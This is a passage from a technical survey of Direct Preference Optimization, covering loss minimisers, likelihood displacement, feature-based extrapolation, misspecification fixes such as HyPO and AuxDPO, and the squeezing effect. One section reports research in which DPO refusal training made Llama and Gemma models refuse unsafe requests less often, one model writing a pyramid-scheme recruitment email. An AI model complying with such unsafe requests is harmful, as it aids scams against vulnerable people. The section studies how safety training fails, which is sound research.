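The problem can arise even when no labels conflict. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider data in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. The loss then approaches its lowest value as the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero, provided the chosen ones keep some probability, however little. Nearly all the probability can be on responses that aren't in the data. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but not which policies minimise the loss.

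Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) give a more general construction in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Starting from any policy that minimises the DPO loss, they scale down the probabilities of all responses in the data by a common factor and spread the freed probability arbitrarily over the other responses. The resulting policy still minimises the loss.

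Rafailov and colleagues ran the recurrent-network experiment mentioned earlier to see how training settles what the loss leaves undecided. The network makes three choices in a row, each from three options, so there are 27 possible paths through a tree. They first fine-tuned it on three demonstrated paths and then trained it on a single preference between two of them. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC (a variant with a hinge loss), each at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

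A substantial share of the probability generally moved to paths outside the preference data and became concentrated on a few of them. The pattern was similar at all three β values. One DPO run appeared to keep much of the probability on the chosen path, but the DPO results were noisy. Rafailov and colleagues ran three repetitions to show this noise, which they see as a sign that the loss has many solutions. The experiment doesn't show that the favoured paths were bad, because its only measure of quality is the one preference in the data.

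### Where gradient descent moves probability

Whether a policy minimises the loss is a separate matter from whether training reaches it. The simplest case to work out is one in which every response has its own independent logit, a number $z_y$ that sets its probability through a softmax:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{z_{y'}}}$$

In the DPO loss the denominators cancel, leaving only the difference $z_w-z_l$ between the chosen and rejected logits. If the current margin between their implicit rewards is $m$ and the learning rate is η, one step of gradient descent on a pair does the following:

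$$z_w\leftarrow z_w+\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m),\qquad z_l\leftarrow z_l-\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

The chosen logit gains exactly what the rejected one loses. The sum of the seen logits therefore stays fixed, and the unseen logits don't move at all. The unseen responses' share of the probability can still change, because it equals

$$\frac{U}{U+\sum_{\text{seen}}e^{z_y}}$$

where $U$ is the constant sum of $e^{z_y}$ over the unseen responses.

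If all the seen responses start with equal logits, the unseen responses' share of probability cannot rise above its starting value. The exponential function is convex, so for a given sum of logits, $\sum e^{z_y}$ over the seen responses is smallest when their logits are equal. Training that separates these logits therefore increases the seen total and lowers the unseen share.

The result changes when the reference favours the rejected response. Suppose the chosen response starts with a probability of 5%, the rejected one with 60%, and all unseen responses together with 35%. The table shows how these probabilities change as training raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected one by the same amount.

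| Logit shift each way | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% | 35% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 19% | 31% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 46% | 10% | 44% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 73% | 2% | 25% | 0.44 |

At first, most of the probability removed from the rejected response goes to unseen responses. Their share peaks at a shift of about 1.24, where the chosen and rejected responses are equally likely, and then falls. With enough training, the chosen response would have almost all the probability, a much better outcome than the worst of the minimisers that Fisch and colleagues describe.

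Training may stop well before then, as it did for most of the wrongly ranked pairs in Chen and colleagues' Pythia run. If the reference favours the rejected response by 20 nats, the peak comes when the two log-probabilities have each shifted by 10 nats in opposite directions, and by then the two responses together have almost no probability left.

With independent logits, one gradient step leaves the logit of a response outside the data unchanged. The response's probability still changes whenever the softmax denominator does, as the table shows, although Kim and colleagues state that it stays the same.

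For whole responses from a real language model, the effect on the denominator is tiny. If each response in a pair has a probability of around $e^{-60}$, unseen responses hold practically all the probability before and after training. The table is more realistic for a single position in the text, where the chosen response continues with a token of 5% probability and the rejected one with a token of 60% probability. With independent logits, the probability of every other token grows by the same factor, so the tokens that were already likely gain the most probability.

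This model also can't produce likelihood displacement from a single pair. The chosen response's probability rises at every step, even while the unseen share grows. The chosen response can become less likely only if other pairs for the same prompt compete with it or if responses share parameters.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, give an example with shared parameters. They trained a three-layer network on four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. Each of the other eight started with a probability of 12%, leaving about 4% for the two unseen responses combined. The chosen responses gained probability at first but later lost it as the unseen ones gained.

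With independent logits, the unseen pair would have stayed at or below 4%. In Yan and colleagues' network, the loss gives no direct gradient to the output weights of the unseen responses, but it changes the hidden layers that feed those weights, which moves the responses' logits. The tree experiment probably works similarly. Fine-tuning on one copy of each demonstration should make the preferred and rejected paths about equally likely, so with independent logits the other paths could have gained little or no probability.

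### A conflicting experiment with 500 responses

Song and colleagues report an experiment that seems to contradict this derivation. They used 500 responses with no shared features and gave each a random reward between −10 and 10. They drew 10,000 pairs from the first 250 responses, labelled them with the Bradley-Terry model and ran DPO for 5,000 iterations. The average probability of the 250 unseen responses went up.

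The plotted average starts at about 0.002, the probability of each response under a uniform distribution over 500 responses. The axis extends to 0.004, where the unseen half would have all the probability. With independent logits and plain gradient descent, the average should never exceed 0.002. If training had fitted the rewards exactly at β = 1, the whole unseen half would have received roughly 0.1% of the probability.

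One possible explanation is the formula for the policy. For a companion experiment, in which responses do share features, Song and colleagues call the policy a softmax but print it without the exponential, as a score divided by the sum of all scores. If the code for the 500-response experiment used that form with one positive weight per response, the policy would be

$$\pi(y)=\frac{w_y}{\sum_{y'}w_{y'}}$$

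Gradient descent with very small steps then keeps the sum of the *squared* seen weights fixed. If two weights both start at 1 and the chosen one rises to 1.3, the rejected one has to fall to about 0.56, so their total drops from 2 to 1.86. From a uniform start, the seen responses can only lose probability under this rule. In the extreme case, a single seen response keeps all the seen weight, and the unseen half holds 94% of the probability. The average probability of an unseen response would then be 0.0038, which fits the range of the plot.

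The missing exponential may be a misprint. Another possible explanation is Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates separately and so would not keep the sum of the logits fixed. Unequal starting logits would also allow some increase, though probably a smaller one. Whatever the cause, the experiment is weak evidence that DPO generally raises the probability of unseen responses when nothing connects them to the data. Whether their probability rises or falls depends on how the policy turns parameters into probabilities and on where it starts.

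### Adding the missing constraint

Since the loss doesn't fix the total probability of the seen responses, a natural repair is to add a term that does. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, find this term within DPO. They split the loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a regulariser that doesn't. Standard DPO computes both only on the labelled responses. If it computed the regulariser over every possible response, any optimum would multiply the reference probability of every unseen response by the same factor. Responses that usually win would get a larger factor, and those that usually lose would get a smaller one.

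Nobody can sum over every response, so Guo and colleagues treat all the unlabelled ones as a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses, which requires no sampling. The loss then penalizes lowering the probabilities of all the labelled responses together. It doesn't control how probability is divided among the unlabelled responses, because only their total enters the loss.

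Song and colleagues' own remedy, *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO), uses samples. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs and samples new responses from the current policy to estimate the KL. The new responses don't need labels or a reward model. In the modified three-response example, the bad policy and the optimum have the same DPO loss, but the KL is about 1.9 nats lower for the optimum. The bad policy would produce C in about one sample in ten, so the penalty would soon take effect.

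They tested HyPO in 2024 on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per setting.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference. The gain is clearer for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, because at 1.4 billion parameters the standard deviation across runs was about 2.4 points for each method. When the larger model was trained for five passes through the data instead of one, KL also grew less with HyPO than with DPO. HyPO's sampling slowed training to four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO.

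Training the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat with DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while training them with HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% against 28.4% for DPO. But HyPO had an extra penalty on long responses in this experiment, so the KL term may not explain all of its advantage.

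HyPO's win rates on summaries remained below those reported for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separately learned reward may generalise better to new responses. HyPO uses new samples to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference, but it doesn't score their quality. Its penalty therefore treats a good unseen response and a bad one alike if the policy has made both more likely by the same factor.

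## A best response missing from the data, recovered through shared features

Song and colleagues show in their Proposition 6.1 that DPO can lower the probability of every response in the data while raising that of a better one outside it. In such a case, HyPO's penalty on distance from the reference hinders improvement.

In the proposition, a list of numerical features, $\phi(y)$, describes each response $y$, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features, $r(y)=w^\top\phi(y)$. The policy uses the same features with its own weights, $w_\pi$, so that $\pi(y)\propto e^{w_\pi^\top\phi(y)}$.

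### Three responses on a line

Song and colleagues prove the proposition with an example that has no prompt and only three responses, A, B and C. Labellers compare A with B many times and never see C.

| Response | Features | Reward | Reference | After DPO at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (usually rejected) | [1, 0] | 1 | 33% | 0.01% |
| B (usually chosen) | [½, ½] | 5.5 | 33% | 1.1% |
| C (never compared) | [0, 1] | 10 | 33% | 98.9% |

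These rewards come from the weights [1, 10]. Both published versions of the example print [10, 1], which would make A worth 10 and C worth 1. A would then be the best response as well as the usual winner, and DPO would raise it to 98.9%, which would contradict the proposition. Swapping the two weights gives the behaviour that Song and colleagues describe, so the printed order is almost certainly a mistake.

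With a reward gap of 4.5, labellers choose B over A 98.9% of the time, and with enough comparisons DPO learns the gap accurately. The steps from A to B and from B to C in feature space are both [−½, ½]. A policy of this form that raises B's implicit reward 4.5 above A's must therefore also raise C's 4.5 above B's.

Each gradient step on a pair that B wins adds a multiple of [−½, ½] to the policy's weights. This lowers A's logit, leaves B's unchanged and raises C's by as much as A's falls. B's logit is always halfway between the other two, so no choice of weights can give B more than a third of the probability, and B loses probability as soon as the policy moves. This likelihood displacement is beneficial here, though a single pair could not cause it if the logits were independent.

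In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that seems to rule out such recovery. Like Kim and colleagues, they say that a gradient step leaves an unseen response's probability unchanged. But their proof treats each response's log ratio as a free variable, which excludes the feature sharing that Proposition 6.1 relies on.

Their experiments are harder to dismiss. Improving the chosen responses consistently improved the policy, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. If DPO mainly continued along the line from rejected to chosen responses, we would expect the rejected ones to matter more, since they help set the line's direction.

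### Measuring coverage with features

C never appears in the data, so its coverage is infinitely bad when measured by probability ratios. Song and colleagues use a measure based on features instead. If μ is the distribution of responses in the data, the measure is

$$c(y)=\phi(y)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(y),\qquad \Sigma_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top\big]$$

A small $c(y)$ means that the data constrain the reward of $y$ well. When the data contain A and B equally often, $c$ is 2 for A and B and 10 for C. If the learned rewards have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, the squared error for a response $y$ can be as large as $c(y)\,\varepsilon$, so a typical error of 0.1 on A and B could become an error of 0.32 on C. The error grows because C's features are twice B's minus A's, so its predicted reward is $2r(B)-r(A)$, and errors of opposite sign on A and B add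 up.

An error of 0.32 hardly matters when C is worth 4.5 more than B. *Global coverage* here requires $c$ to have a finite average under every policy, which it does if the features in the data span the whole feature space. This is a far weaker requirement than having every response in the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also bases its analysis on feature-level coverage.

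Song and colleagues' version wrongly assumes that the data give the reward of each response, when comparisons give only differences in reward. If C's features were [0, 0], its reward and its $c$ would both be 0, and a $c$ of 0 implies no error. But gradient descent on comparisons of A and B would lower A's logit and leave the other two unchanged, so C would rise from 16% to 27% even though it would be the worst of the three. For comparisons, the condition should be that the *difference* between an unseen response and a seen one lies in a direction that the labelled pairs cover. The original example meets this condition, since C differs from B exactly as B differs from A.

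### The same comparisons with a bad unseen response

The example also assumes that the reward is linear in the features. Suppose A is still worth 1 and B 5.5, but C is worth 0. The comparisons between A and B don't change, so neither does the loss, and DPO returns the same policy, with 98.9% of its probability on C. That policy's average reward is now about 0.06, compared with 2.2 for the reference.

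A developer who looked only at the training run could not tell the good case from the bad one. In both cases the DPO loss is the same, the policy is 1.04 nats from the reference and $c$ is 10 for C. The cases differ only in whether the features still predict the reward beyond B, and comparisons between A and B provide no evidence about that. (The same geometry can raise "Yes" when a model learns to prefer "No" to "Never".)

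Song and colleagues say that successful extrapolation is not guaranteed. A small error could lead DPO to favour a response whose features are nearly identical to those of the best one, but they consider this harmless because such a response would be nearly as good. That is true if the reward is linear. In a language model, however, two responses can have similar internal representations and differ greatly in their value to a user.

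More comparisons would give limited help in the bad case. If labellers compared all three pairs equally often, DPO at β = 1 would move slightly towards A and earn about 2.22, while always answering B would earn 5.5. No policy of this form can earn much more than 2.22, because none can give B more than a third of the probability.

### An experiment with 16 features

Song and colleagues also tested the favourable case in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. They drew the feature vectors for 99 responses at random and scaled each so that the absolute values of its entries summed to one. The last response had a 1 for the first feature and 0 for the rest. In the true reward, the first feature had a weight of 5 and every other feature had a random weight between −2 and 2, so no response could have a higher reward than the last one.

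They then generated 10,000 labelled pairs from the first 50 responses, whose features span all 16 dimensions. The best response was not among those 50. They trained one policy with DPO and another with RLHF.

With both methods, the average log-probability of a sample of preferred responses fell while that of the unseen best response rose. Under a uniform reference, each response starts at 1%, and the scale of the DPO plot suggests that the best response finished with at least 10%. Proposition 6.1 predicts this pattern when responses share features, which they did not in the 500-response experiment.

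The best response was probably far outside the data. If the random features were symmetric around zero, most of the compared responses were worth between −1 and 1, while the best was worth 5. Its $c$ would have been well over 100, against an average of 16 for the compared responses. Even so, 10,000 comparisons are plenty for estimating 16 weights.

The experiment therefore shows that DPO can extrapolate a long way when the reward is exactly linear in features that the policy also uses. Song and colleagues built that linearity into the simulation, so the result is little evidence of how often it holds in language models.

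### When the policy cannot express the reward

Labellers never saw C in the bad version of the three-response example. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can go wrong even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

They start by working out what DPO finds with unlimited data. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express with some setting of its parameters, and let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of times labellers compare $y$ with $y'$. If the true reward is $r^*$, DPO finds

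$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{y,y'}n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{r^*}(y\text{ beats }y')\,\Big\|\,P_r(y\text{ beats }y')\Big)$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, DPO can predict every pair perfectly and the comparison counts make no difference. Otherwise the model is *misspecified*, so reducing errors on some pairs means leaving errors on others, and DPO gives more weight to the pairs that labellers compare most often.

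Their example has a best response worth 2, a middle one worth 1 and a worst one worth 0. The reference gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$ for the best response, $e^{\theta}$ for the middle one and 1 for the worst. The best response's probability rises above a third only when θ is negative, which also lowers the middle response's probability.

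At β = 1, comparisons between the best and middle responses fit perfectly at θ = −0.5, and those between the best and worst fit perfectly at θ = −2. But comparisons between the middle and worst responses fit at θ = 1. The outcome depends on how many comparisons of each kind the data contains.

| Comparisons: best–middle, best–worst, middle–worst | θ | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
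| Reference | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |

In the last row, training makes the best response less likely than the worst one, although every label distribution is accurate. Multiplying all three counts by a million would give the same policy. DPO moves in the wrong direction whenever the middle–worst pair is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two pairs. This threshold doesn't depend on β, but a smaller β makes the movement larger. At β = 0.1, the counts in the last row give θ = 4, and the probability of the best response drops to 0.03%.

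This is worse than ordinary likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response still becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Here the middle response overtakes the best one even though the best one wins most of their comparisons. The failure doesn't depend on the optimiser, because it occurs in the policy that minimises the loss.

Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the best policy, since the reference in their example gives every response a probability of one third. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which also assumes that DPO's implicit rewards are accurate on samples from the reference. Good coverage only keeps a small error on those samples from growing on other responses. In the last row, the mean squared error of the implicit rewards is about 1.04 even after the best constant shift, which is large for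 rewards between 0 and 2.

RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this failure. The reward model would score all three responses correctly, and RLHF would then look for the best policy of the permitted form, so the comparison counts would no longer matter. This works only if the reward model is more expressive than the policy, because a reward model limited to the same single parameter would produce the same error as DPO.

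### Offsets for what the policy cannot express

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO. It adds a trainable offset, $\delta$, to the implicit reward of each response in the data:

$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)+\delta(y_w)-\delta(y_l)\big)$$

Unrestricted offsets could explain all the labels by themselves, leaving the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires that

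$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]=0$$

The offsets can then account only for the parts of the reward that would not change the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy. In the example, the best and middle responses must have the same offset, while the worst can have a different one. The offsets can therefore help account for both responses beating the worst, but θ alone must account for the best beating the middle one. This requires θ = −0.5 at β = 1, whatever the comparison counts, and the average reward rises to 1.20.

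The derivation is accurate only for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference. At β = 1, the best policy of this form has θ close to −1 and earns 1.42, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half as far as it should.

Researchers tested AuxDPO in 2025 on Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. AuxDPO models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one more often than DPO models did in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. A more useful measure for users was the accuracy of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, after training on the UltraFeedback preference dataset.

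| Training | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in history |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.4% | 38.1% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 32.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 38.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 47.4% |

AuxDPO clearly helped here, but it may not have done so by correcting misspecification. The 8-billion-parameter model has thousands of times more parameters than UltraFeedback has responses, so near the reference it can probably express almost any reward on those responses. If so, only all-zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. But Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint with a soft penalty and add a term that keeps the offsets from vanishing, so the gains could come from the extra freedom this gives the offsets.

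Some of their evidence does fit the theory. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which leaves the policy less able to express the reward. They didn't vary the comparison counts in any of the language-model experiments, so those experiments don't show that imbalanced counts cause the failure in practice. AuxDPO reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

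### Preferences that no reward can explain

A larger model can express more rewards, but it can't remove the kind of misspecification that Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. This occurs when no reward makes the Bradley-Terry model fit labellers' preferences. Cyclic preferences are the obvious case, but preferences that rank responses consistently can also fail to fit.

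Suppose labellers choose X over Y 73% of the time and Y over Z 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each result implies a reward gap of 1, so X's reward should be 2 above Z's and X should beat Z 88% of the time. If X beats Z only 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three results. Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch by adding the log-odds around the triangle, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 here and would give 0 if the preferences fit Bradley-Terry. They prove that a large enough network can reduce DPO's excess over the best possible loss to at most about 1/24 of the average squared mismatch. They also prove that some excess remains however large the network is, provided the preference probabilities and the learned scores stay within fixed limits.

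A policy that extrapolates is most at risk when X and Z are never compared. The other two pairs then fit perfectly, and the loss does not show that the predicted 88% is wrong. AuxDPO's theory does not fix this, because its offsets also assign a single score to each response.

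## Refusal training that made a model refuse less

In 2024, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had no other aim, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the fall. They attribute it to likelihood displacement, which they define by comparing the model before and after training. Displacement has occurred on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ if the loss has gone down and

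$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y_w\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y_w\mid x)$$

The definition does not specify where the probability goes, so displacement can be benign or catastrophic. Almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics because few answers are correct.

### One-word answers

Researchers had earlier attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt was a question about whether the model would say a given statement. In each run, they did brief supervised fine-tuning on such answers, then 100 DPO steps at β = 0.1.

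The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over up to ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
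| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the gains went to other spellings of the chosen word, such as "yes" for "Yes". When the answers had similar meanings, words with a different meaning also gained.

Most of these harmful gains were brief. In the OLMo runs that preferred "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points after five steps, but by step 25 the largest gain was 90 points, for a lower-case "no". In four of the six rows, including both Gemma rows, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than at the start, so the before-and-after definition would not count these as displacement. The early steps may still be more relevant, because ordinary preference training doesn't repeat one prompt 100 times.

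### Why probability can move to the opposite answer

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. It also has a list of numbers for each token $z$ in its vocabulary, the output embedding $W_z$. The token's logit is the inner product $W_z^\top h$. For a one-token pair, the DPO loss depends on the difference between two logits, $(W_w-W_l)^\top h$, so gradient descent pushes the hidden state along $W_w-W_l$. This changes the logit of every other token in proportion to

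$$W_z^\top(W_w-W_l)$$

If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, subtracting one embedding from the other removes much of what they share. The remaining direction may be largely unrelated to the chosen token. In Gemma-2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" has a component of 0.16 along the embedding of "No" and 3.14 perpendicular to it.

In a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, the output embedding of "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then pushes it towards positive numbers.

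| Shift in the hidden state | Never (−2) | No (−1) | Yes (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 1 | 1% | 70% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 25% | 75% |

"No" starts 18 times as likely as "Never" and ends 133 times as likely, so the loss falls throughout. The same geometry recovered the best response in the three-response feature example, where the response further along the line was better than the chosen one. Here, that response is the opposite of what the labeller wanted.

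If the labeller had preferred "No" to "Yes", training would shift the model in the opposite direction. A shift of −2 would put "Never" at 29%, "No" at 71% and "Yes" below 0.1%. "No" would still lose probability, but only to another negative answer.

The illustration keeps the output embeddings fixed, but in real training they move too, which directly raises the chosen token's logit and counteracts displacement. Razin and colleagues prove that the downward pressure on the chosen token grows with the inner product $W_w^\top W_l$ and with how closely the embeddings of other likely tokens align with the push. Their theorem describes a single moment of training, so it doesn't cover the later reversals in the OLMo runs.

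### The refusal experiment

For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. They used two chat models that already refused most of these, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model answered every prompt twice, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and when both answers had the same label, a small reward model chose between them.

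Both models usually refused, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two answers were nearly identical refusals, but after training the model wrote the email.

Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models showed similar drops on held-out prompts. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 59 nats for Gemma and 48 for Llama, though the Llama figure has a standard deviation of 22 across three runs.

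Razin and colleagues liken a pair of refusals to the words "No" and "Never". Training a model to prefer one polite refusal to another teaches it little about refusing, and lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowers that of the chosen one because the two are so similar. The lost probability then goes to answers that comply.

The last step is the least certain. Refusal rates also fell when they trained only on pairs in which both responses were non-refusals. In the one-dimensional picture, pushing down one compliant answer and its near neighbours could just as easily have made refusals more common. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the tie-breaking model's choices don't explain the drop. Their theory predicts when the chosen response will lose probability, but they say it is hard to characterise which full responses gain it.

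Refusal may be a fairly fragile behavior that many kinds of update weaken. Razin and colleagues cite several earlier findings that supervised fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can also make a model less safe.

### Scoring pairs by similarity

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

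$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w^\top H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The paper's theorem gives each pair of positions its own coefficient. CHES simplifies this by setting every coefficient to one, although only about 69% of the measured coefficients were positive.

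They tested the score on the UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm datasets. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles and trained on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the severity of displacement exactly. Training on high-scoring pairs sharply lowered the probability of chosen responses, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, nor the similarity of the two final hidden states predicted displacement.

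Length probably accounts for some of this success. Almost all hidden states in these models point in broadly similar directions, so their sum is larger for a longer response. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a 10-token chosen response and a 20-token rejected one would score 200 − 100 = 100, while swapping them would give 200 − 400 = −200. In the real data, the rejected response in high-scoring pairs was often longer than the chosen one. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore used a version of the score that averages over positions instead of summing, which gives zero for both orderings of the example.

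The experiment compared three methods. The first kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. The second kept all the pairs and added a supervised term that rewards high probability for the chosen response. The third used "gold" pairs, each with a refusal and a non-refusal that human raters had labelled.

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
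|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop, but less gain than with filtering |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |

Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did, even with that term's weight tuned to give the most refusals. Yet the chosen refusals still became much less likely under filtering, while the supervised term made them far more likely. Most of the probability lost under filtering must have gone to other refusals, which makes this displacement benign. The log-probability of the chosen response was therefore a poor guide to how often the model refused.

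The amount of training also differed. With a batch size of 32, one pass over all the pairs takes about 12 updates, while one pass over the roughly 18 filtered pairs takes one. Fewer updates would not by themselves make a model refuse more, but they could help explain why refusals didn't fall. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of fewer updates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs by score gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

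### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain falling probabilities differently. They start from what happens when training pushes down a single token $l$. With learning rate η, one gradient step changes the logits as follows:

$$z_l\leftarrow z_l-\eta\,(1-\pi(l)),\qquad z_i\leftarrow z_i+\eta\,\pi(i)\ \text{ for every other token } i$$

Tokens that are already likely get the largest boost. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect* because pushing a token down squeezes probability into the most likely token. A made-up example with one large step (η = 1) shows that the effect depends on which token training pushes down.

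| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D, which has a probability of only 1%, raises A by ten percentage points, most of which come from B and C. Pushing down A raises all the others. Squeezing is therefore most severe when the rejected response is unlikely under the policy, as it often is when another model wrote it. Ren and Sutherland see this as one reason training on the policy's own samples works better.

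They tested the idea on Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. During DPO they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both and several unrelated texts, and found that all became less likely. To see where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

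The model's predictions became much more concentrated, but the model didn't necessarily start to write one particular bad response, since the most likely token can change during training and the measurement always follows the chosen text. Paraphrases of the chosen response lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one, so some of the preference carried over to unseen text.

The proposed remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so lowering their probability during DPO causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model won about 47% of comparisons with a normally fine-tuned one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3.

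Razin and colleagues object that squeezing alone can't cause displacement in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analyse. DPO pushes the chosen token up as well as the rejected token down, and at the same position the effects of these two pushes on every other logit cancel, as in the earlier calculation with independent logits. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token never loses probability if the hidden state is fixed.

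The objection is weaker for longer responses. Once two responses diverge, the model predicts from different text in each, so the pushes no longer act at the same position and may not cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing becomes more complicated here, and say that Razin and colleagues' conclusions agree well with their own.

The refusal experiment is harder to explain by squeezing. The models had written both responses themselves, and most of their responses were refusals. If training had only moved probability towards responses that were already likely, refusals should have become more common.

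### Tests and disputes from 2025 and 2026

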